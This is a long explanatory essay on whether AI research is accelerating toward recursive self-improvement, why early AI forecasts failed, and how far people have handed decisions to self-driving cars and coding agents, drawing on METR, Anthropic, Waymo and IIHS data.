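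According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind this figure. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors, and METR acknowledged that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the redactions particularly frustrated critics who already doubted METR's independence because it relies on Anthropic for access.

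Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's models improved only about twice as fast as before. People may overestimate how much time a tool saves them, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

There are other explanations for Anthropic's faster progress. Naam argues that much of the acceleration in its public models came from catching up with competitors. A company that starts behind can improve quickly for a while without speeding up progress at the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

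Evidence from the rest of the industry is less dramatic. iXBT reports that OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only about 17 per cent higher, and the two periods differ.

Unreleased models could partly reconcile these findings, because a public index cannot include them. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Including the internal models makes a lasting change more plausible. So Anthropic has probably sped up, but the claim that AI is the main reason still rests largely on METR's judgement of evidence it could not publish.

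In Yudkowsky's chain reaction, the rate keeps rising, so a single doubling would not qualify even if it lasted. One year of data with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 is not enough to tell whether the rate doubled and then held steady or is still rising.

### Better agents and more failures

When METR announced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it wrote that capabilities were increasing very rapidly "in some sense" but that the connection with real-world impact was unclear. One reason is that success varies by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those launching them, and 25 per cent of those writing code to run finished models. A manager could reasonably leave the monitoring to an agent and keep people on the code, but a rising average would not show either decision.

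Harm can also grow while agents improve. Suppose a research team gives its agents 100 tasks a month and they complete 23 per cent, failing 77. Some months later they complete 46 per cent, and this encourages the team to give them 1,100 tasks a month. They now fail 594, almost eight times as many. Most of these failures may do no harm, because a researcher sees the broken code and deletes it. But faulty code that looks correct and goes into a live system unreviewed could do more damage than all the earlier failures together.

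## Why progress was slower than early researchers expected

People have forecast rapid progress in AI since research began, and the best-known early forecasts were wrong by decades. Sceptics often cite these errors against forecasts that extrapolate from today's trends. Whether that is fair depends on why the early forecasts failed and whether the same causes still apply.

### What the early researchers predicted

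*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) planned a two-month, ten-person study of how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for people, and improve themselves. The researchers thought that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" in a single summer, a prediction too vague to judge right or wrong. They accepted that computers might be too slow and have too little memory, but thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

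Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh in November 1957. He and Allen Newell published the speech as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the predictions.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
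| A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | A computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem in 1976, but people had conjectured it and planned the proof |
| Critics accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value | Hard to judge, since the prediction does not name the critics |
| Most theories in psychology take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them | Most did not |

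Simon and Newell's chess prediction therefore took forty years to come true instead of ten. The mathematician Richard Bellman had objected to their predictions at once. According to their reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), he complained that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

Simon's most famous forecast is that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date it to his 1965 book, *The shape of automation for men and management*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such quotations to their sources in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960. Machines were still far short of that capability in both 1980 and 1985, the two possible deadlines.

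Simon's forecast was less extreme about delegation. He expected people to keep the tasks where machines had the smallest advantage, even if a machine could do them. His examples included manual work in rough surroundings, driving earth-moving equipment, and face-to-face services.

Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", which puts his deadline in the 1990s. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine also quoted him as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser found other plain errors in the article, including the name "Ronald" for Alan Turing.

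In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems by 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his forecast back sixteen years, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years.

These men were probably more optimistic than their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27 per cent expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42 per cent thought they would take more than 50. The survey came after several disappointments, so the same people might have answered differently in 1957. But other evidence also suggests that people who make public predictions are more optimistic. AI Impacts (2015) found that surveys tended to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar groups.

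In 1966 ALPAC, an American advisory committee, found that there had been "no machine translation of general scientific text, and none is in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled its funding for machine translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government, which then ended its support for AI research at all but two universities.

### Too little computing power

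Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought early researchers' computers were too slow. In a 1998 essay, he estimated that a program would need about a billion instructions per second to match what the human retina does. Because the brain is roughly 100,000 times larger than the retina, he estimated that matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. Most AI programs between 1960 and 1990 had only about one million instructions per second available, because as prices fell, researchers bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones.

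Closing a hundred-millionfold gap in computing power takes about 27 doublings. If computing power doubled every year from 1990, the gap would close in 2017, and if it doubled every 18 months, in 2030. The estimate of the brain's computing power is very rough, but an error of a factor of ten changes the total by only about three doublings. On this account, nobody could have met the deadlines of the 1950s and 1960s, however good their programs were.

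Slow hardware doesn't fully explain the delay, because faster machines help little if the method is wrong. Suppose a program must find the right order for a series of steps by trying every possible order, a million a second. With 10 steps it takes under four seconds, with 15 about 15 days, and with 20 about 77,000 years. A computer a hundred million times faster would finish the 20 steps in about seven hours, but 25 steps would still take it nearly 5,000 years. Programmers call this growth a combinatorial explosion.

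Computing power became far more useful once researchers had deep learning, in which a large network of simple units adjusts its own settings by working through examples, so nobody has to write the rules. Claude Shannon, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, had guessed in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a machine in which no single component had an easily described function. But the simulated networks of his time had a few thousand cells at most, and he did not expect spectacular results from them within a decade or two. Deep learning and faster chips have together removed this obstacle for images and text.

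### Easy for people, hard for machines

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts like an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which had refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. People see and walk without effort, so they don't notice how difficult these skills are or know how to write down the steps.

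By 1957 one computer could play a fair game of draughts and another could design small electric motors to order. More than a decade later, the Stanford robot Shakey could still barely get down a straight corridor. Many early researchers believed that chess contained the essence of intelligence, so they took success at a task that is unusually easy for computers as a sign that other intelligent abilities would follow.

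Underestimating perception can't be the whole reason researchers predicted dates that were too early, because some early researchers already knew which tasks were hard. Shannon listed pattern recognition, judgement and insight among the things computers did badly. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the intelligence of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts, but he still guessed 1978.

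Deep learning has removed much of the paradox for images and speech, because a network can learn from examples what nobody could write down as rules. Some of it lasted longer in office work. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best systems at the end of 2024 could do only about a quarter of a set of simple computer tasks, such as duplicating a slide, although one model had solved the same share of a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. A year later, the best systems could do 73 per cent of the computer tasks. Progress has been slower on physical work in unfamiliar places, perhaps because there are far fewer recordings of hands at work than photographs and pages of text.

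### Toy problems and common sense

Early programs worked in small, well-defined worlds where the programmer had already decided what was relevant. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, that people cope with open-ended situations by noticing what matters without going through a list of rules.

In 1960, the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel illustrated the difficulty with a sentence to be translated, "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that the pen must be a child's playpen because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Somebody has to supply that fact to a rule-based program, and there is no end to the facts it might need. Adding facts also gives the program more combinations to search, and Lighthill named this combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments.

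Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be poor, but concluded that it was largely correct and for roughly the right reasons. He admits he might not have seen this at the time. A reader in the 1960s also had to tell good critics from bad ones. The librarian Mortimer Taube had attacked AI in 1961 using Gödel's incompleteness theorem, but his argument would seem to rule out intelligent brains as well.

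Dreyfus's argument is also narrower than its wording suggests. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer that ran hand-written rules. His argument explains why that method stalled, but does not show that machines cannot acquire common sense in some other way. Language models now handle Bar-Hillel's sentence easily, and machine translation is an everyday product. The gap between tidy and untidy problems has narrowed but not closed. METR found recent models weaker on tasks that depend on judgement than on those a program can check.

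### Money that came and went

A funding cycle can delay a field by itself. Researchers promise too much to win support, the results disappoint, the money stops, and people leave for other work. The clearest case is neural networks, the approach that later succeeded and led to today's models. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple versions could not do certain things, and support for the whole approach then dwindled to almost nothing.

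The cycle repeated in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as rules. One of them configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Researchers had already coined the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, at a panel where senior scientists warned their colleagues not to exaggerate again.

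Funding cuts do not explain the early failures, though, because the failures came first. Simon and Newell's ten-year deadline passed in 1967, well before Lighthill's report, and the translation projects failed while they still had money. Historians also disagree about when the bad years were. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, counts 1975 to 1985 as "boomtimes". It is also unclear whether more money would have achieved much for neural networks when computers could simulate only a few thousand cells.

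As the field has grown, it has come to rely less on a few government agencies, because AI companies now have paying customers. But investors can lose patience too, so funding cuts could slow progress again.

### Demonstrations and dependable performance

When Simon and Newell made their predictions, one program could learn to distinguish the letter A from the letter O, and another could prove some theorems in logic. Simon warned his audience that examples were "still very few". A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, described the "first-step fallacy", the belief that anyone who gets a simple program to work is already on the way to a machine with practical intelligence.

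A useful product must succeed nearly every time on cases its users choose, so one success on a case its makers chose is enough only for a demonstration. Danny Hillis, who later designed supercomputers, visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974 and found it growing explosively. When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, he found that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", because the methods did not work on larger problems.

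This explains why the forecasts were too early, not why the research was slow. Someone who mistakes a demonstration for a nearly finished product will be disappointed even if progress is fast. Not every demonstration is misleading, as the expert system at Digital showed.

Of the five explanations, this one has changed least. Forecasters made the same mistake about driverless cars in the 2010s. A software agent that succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person several hours may be dependable only on tasks that take a person minutes or less. Deep learning has produced much better demonstrations, but scale alone has not made it easy to judge how far they are from dependable performance.

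### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away. They took 95 dated predictions from a collection going back to 1950 and reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive.

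That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The column used instead recorded how each forecaster had reached the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of the options. As a result, Good, Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the criticism and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

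The predicted dates still clustered, but less strongly. Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the forecaster's field and counted those that fell 10 to 25 years ahead. Those predictions made up 54 per cent of the total among people working on general AI, 47 per cent among futurists, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among everyone else.

The data have other limits. Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists, or a single series of interviews. The failed predictions also had to be fairly short-range, because a 1990 prediction that AI would arrive in 2040 could not have been proved wrong by 2012. Their similarity to the other forecasts is therefore weak evidence that the newer ones will fail too. The study gives good reason to distrust dates based only on intuition, but it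 can't show that AI will arrive later than those dates.

### Forecasts that were too low

More recent forecasts have often underestimated progress. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts to predict the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from programming contests. When the paper *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced the test, the best model solved none of these problems on its first attempt. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

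GPT-5.2's score applies to the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The designers keep adding new contest problems so that models cannot have seen the answers in training, and the same model could do worse on a later set if it were harder. The institute will still count at least 33 per cent as the outcome, so the forecast for 2026 was too low regardless of later scores.

The problem set may also have been very small. A reader commenting under the institute's post put it at 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If that is right, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's success rate on such problems runs from about 12 to 62 per cent. The experts clearly underestimated the score, but it is much less clear that they underestimated the model's ability. Their error does fit a pattern, since the institute had earlier found that experts underestimated progress on three other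 tests.

Not everyone guessed too low. Epoch AI examined the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
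| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasters had volunteered, mostly through a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Even so, they mostly avoided the mistakes of the 1950s. Their forecasts were roughly right about mathematics and machine learning, somewhat too high about software, and far too low about revenue. However, predicting a test score one year ahead is easier than predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because forecasters can extend a recent trend and soon learn whether they were right.

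### Delay and the shape of progress

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from a great deal of ordinary work, which they call "grind", from progress that depends on a new insight. People can forecast grind fairly well, but an insight may arrive next year or not for a century. The causes of delay differ in a similar way, and what people expect when a delay ends depends on its cause.

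Two hypothetical fields each have 100 problems to solve. In the first, every problem needs a computer that does not exist until year 50, after which researchers solve them all in five years. In the second, the problems have nothing in common, and researchers solve two a year. A forecast of success by year 20 would be equally wrong for both fields. By year 45, researchers have solved none of the problems in the first field and 90 in the second, yet the two fields finish only five years apart.

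A field's partial successes are a better guide to whether it will advance suddenly or gradually than the lateness of its final goal, which is consistent with both. In AI, the evidence from partial successes is mixed. Chess programs improved steadily for decades, as one would expect if many small obstacles stood in the way. Image recognition and translation seem to have lacked key requirements, because they improved quickly once researchers had enough computing power, enough examples and a method that could use both.

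AI agents could become reliable gradually or suddenly, depending on why they fail. If they fail at messy tasks for thousands of unrelated reasons, developers will have to fix these problems a few at a time, and reliability should improve gradually. If most of the failures have one cause, such as an inability to learn from experience on the job, a single new method could remove many of them at once. In 1977, John McCarthy, who had helped plan the Dartmouth summer workshop, thought that AI still needed conceptual breakthroughs and estimated that it would take between five and 500 years.

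## How people have handed decisions over in driving and in software

Delegation to machines is best documented in driving and programming. For cars, the measure is miles driven with nobody at the wheel. For software agents, the main measures are how long people let an agent work before it stops and how often they approve its actions in advance.

### What the companies promised

| Forecast | Due | What happened |
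|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012: ordinary people will be able to experience self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo, formerly Google's car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | This had still not happened in mid-December 2025 |
| Ford, 2016: cars with no steering wheel or pedals will carry ride-hailing passengers | 2021 | Argo AI, the company developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
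| John Zimmer of Lyft, 2016: self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People drove nearly all of them |
| Waymo, 2018: a fleet of up to 20,000 Jaguars could give a million rides a day | Early 2020s | About 4,000 vehicles gave half a million rides a week in 2026 |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis will be on the road | 2020 | Tesla had about 1,500 cars registered for driverless use in Texas in November 2026 |

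By then, Musk had been making such promises for more than a decade, according to Ya Libnan's *Tesla shares close at 2025 high after Musk confirms driverless Robotaxi tests* (2025). The figure for Waymo's rides comes from Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), and the figure for Tesla's Texas fleet comes from Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026).

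Brin was about three years too early, a fairly small error for a new technology. The forecasts about scale were much less accurate. Eight years after Waymo talked of a million rides a day, it was providing about a fourteenth of that. A car that could operate without a driver somewhere in Phoenix would have fulfilled Brin's forecast, whereas the others mostly required companies to build large fleets, win permits and find passengers in many cities. Private cars are further behind. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that Tesla's customers may be able to use their cars without supervising them from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside zones where Tesla already runs taxis.

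### From a supervised car to an empty seat

A driverless taxi (Level 4 on SAE's scale) can be far harder to build than a car that needs a watchful driver (Level 2), though they are only two levels apart, because a supervising driver prevents most of the crashes the car's mistakes would cause. Suppose a car makes one mistake every 10,000 miles that would cause a crash, and its driver catches 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. The car will crash once every million miles on average. To match that record without a driver, it would have to make a hundred times fewer of these mistakes.

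The crash record of supervised cars doesn't show whether they have reached that point. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that test cars with a safety driver in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers, but this rate reflects the driver and the machine together. To estimate how the machine would have done alone, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) applied this method to 6.1 million supervised miles. At that time Waymo had driven only about 65,000 miles without anyone at the wheel.

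In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people make poor backups for machines. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest. The operator must also watch for failures, but people can't closely watch a display for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Skills fade without practice, and an operator who has not been controlling the process has little sense of its current state. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would come in at least 15 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A driver who has to take over a car has only seconds to understand the situation.

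Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. In the example above, suppose the car becomes ten times better and makes a dangerous mistake once every 100,000 miles. If its bored driver now catches 90 per cent of those mistakes instead of 99 per cent, the car still crashes once every million miles.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers take to resume control. They had 26 people ride in a simulated car at 70 miles per hour and take over when prompted, without any emergency. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was roughly 4.6 seconds after only watching the road and 6.1 seconds after reading. At that speed, a car covers about 190 metres in 6 seconds and 800 metres in 26.

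Drivers also need time to steer steadily after they take back the wheel. In another simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that this took 35 to 40 seconds. Drivers respond faster when a situation is urgent, so the slowest times from a calm test overstate the danger in an emergency. But an urgent takeover also leaves less time to understand what is wrong.

When Google lent its employees partly automated cars for their commute in the early 2010s, it found that they stopped paying attention to the road. Cameras showed them using their phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping at motorway speed. Google gave up on a product that would hand control back to a driver and concentrated on cars that would never need one. Cars that let the driver look away until the system alerts them to take over, which SAE classes as Level 3, remain very rare.

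### Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second because false alarms were common. The operator had been looking at her phone, and the software sounded a warning only about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

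Uber therefore depended on its operator most when, by Bainbridge's argument, she would have been least ready. A few months earlier, the company had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The second case involved no handover. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. It misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

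Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, and a Level 4 car has to bring itself to a safe stop without help. But a human driver who had hit somebody would probably have got out to look before moving the car. With nobody on board, the car had to make even the fallback decision correctly by itself. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and said the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

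### Waymo's driverless miles

Waymo has published the longest record of driving with nobody at the wheel. The last column shows how fast the total grew since the date in the row above.

| Date | Total driverless miles | Average miles added per week |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 1 million | |
| October 2023 | 7.1 million | about 150,000 |
| December 2024 | about 50 million | about 700,000 |
| September 2025 | 127 million | about 2 million |
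| December 2025 | 170.7 million | about 3.3 million |
| March 2026 | 220 million | about 3.8 million |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | about 3.9 million |

The first total comes from Waymo (2023) and the latest from Waymo's safety hub, a website that compares the company's crash rates with those of human drivers. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) relays the total for September 2025, and its *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) relays the one for March 2026. The December 2025 total comes from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

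Growth was very fast but not abrupt, and it slowed in the first half of 2026. The slowdown may partly reflect how Waymo counts, since these totals cover five urban areas and the company was operating in 15 by November. Not every mile replaces a decision that a taxi driver would have made for a passenger. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave a record of about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, but that its cars were empty for nearly half their miles.

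### Comparing crashes

A fair comparison between self-driving cars and human drivers has to count the same kind of crash for both. Self-driving companies must report even slight contact to the federal government, whereas about a third of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police. Waymo's analysts therefore focus on crashes in which someone reports an injury or an airbag inflates. They count every such crash involving one of the company's driverless cars, regardless of fault, and divide by the miles driven.

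The human benchmark comes from police reports on passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. The analysts raise the injury rate to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that go unreported, and adjust the benchmark to reflect the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.

Waymo researchers have published comparisons of this kind in peer-reviewed journals. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. Over the first 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80 per cent fewer injury crashes and 55 per cent fewer police-reported crashes than the benchmark. A later paper covered 56.7 million miles and split crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

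According to the safety hub's figures to June 2026, the cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82 per cent. The human figure includes a correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the figure would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be 74 per cent. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the hub applies no such correction and reports a reduction of 95 per cent, or roughly three crashes compared with the 58 expected at the human rate.

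The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that its researchers reviewed the reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. They found 64 of these in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is very close to Waymo's own figure, but the two sources disagree about individual cities.

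| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes, according to Waymo | Reduction in police-reportable crashes, according to IIHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | None (4% more crashes) |

Of these four cities, San Francisco is Waymo's best by the company's own measure and its second worst by the IIHS measure. The small number of miles driven may explain the IIHS result for Austin, but that explanation is less convincing for San Francisco. Some of the gap must arise because the two sources count different crashes over different periods. Waymo's own crash rate is similar in all four cities, so its 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco depends heavily on an estimate that human drivers there have more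 than three times as many injury crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but the exact percentage for any one city deserves little weight.

Critics have also objected that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports their argument that the comparison mainly proves the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tested a similar idea using insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars with modern driver assistance, so newer equipment explains very little of the difference.

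Even the IIHS study relied on Waymo for its mileage. The researchers could not calculate a crash rate for Cruise or Amazon's Zoox because those companies do not publish their driverless miles. Waymo also changes its software constantly, so Bryan Reimer of MIT warned that miles from earlier years may not reflect how the current software drives.

### Off the freeways

Waymo's cars can also fail in ways that a crash rate doesn't show. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred them from all freeways in the state, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 six days earlier. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

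Waymo said the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not have raised its crash rate. The safety hub's benchmark also excludes freeways. The department still considered the cars an imminent hazard because workers and equipment were in the closed lanes.

Waymo had opened freeway rides to passengers in California only a year before. It suspended them in May 2026 after similar mistakes, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June to correct the software, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. When the same problem returned in November, Waymo suspended freeway rides in every state, although the order covered only California. Rides on ordinary streets continued, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

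On other roads, Waymo's cars have had trouble with flooded streets and stopped school buses. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, even though the crash rate per million miles was falling.

Tesla is Waymo's main rival in the United States. In June 2026 it had roughly 50 taxis in Austin, while Waymo had 250 or more, according to ARY News' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). By 17 November Tesla had overtaken Waymo in driverless vehicles registered in Texas, with 1,507 to Waymo's 1,321. But a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, and Tesla had driven only about 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September. Federal regulators opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering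 wheel, one day after it entered service in Austin.

A car with an empty driver's seat may still rely on people elsewhere. Engadget's *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026) reports that some earlier Tesla rides that looked unsupervised turned out to have remote human drivers. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for help when they have trouble, so Reimer prefers to describe them as highly automated, with "a lot of human components behind the scenes".

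### How long people leave an agent alone

Nobody needs a permit to let a software agent work unattended, and no public register lists such agents. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that reads, writes and runs computer code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sets of data.

The first dataset consists of Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) made by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot link these calls into sessions, so it can't see what an agent did next. To protect privacy, Claude did most of the classifying, including how risky an action was and whether a person seemed to be involved.

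Anthropic measured autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat from mid-January.

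The rise was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed, since better models alone should have produced sudden jumps. This is plausible, but users take time to discover what a new model can do, so a sudden gain in ability could still have produced a gradual rise. The fall may have happened because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and newcomers give the agent less freedom. People also returned from their holidays to more tightly defined work.

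Users handed over more decisions as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any individual action in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 per cent among experienced users. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong, so they have more reason to interrupt than beginners who approve each step.

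These figures compare different people as well as different amounts of experience. The graph covers only users who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

In the sample of tool calls, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was lower for complex goals (67 per cent of calls) than for very simple ones (87 per cent).

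Anthropic checked some of these classifications by hand and found that Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when none was involved, so it regards the 73 per cent as an upper bound. The 0.8 per cent amounts to about 8,000 actions in this sample alone. The percentages give most weight to agents that make many calls, especially coding agents, so a customer-service agent that sends one irreversible message a day hardly affects them.

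### How large is the overhang?

Anthropic concludes that models could handle significantly more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. It compares the longest turns it measured, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It also reports that between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on its own staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

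The first comparison makes the gap look larger than it is, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR's five hours are how long the tasks take a person, so an agent that works four times as fast would need 75 minutes, less than twice as long as those turns. The model also fails half the time on tasks of that length, so a user who doesn't leave an agent alone with one may have judged the risk well.

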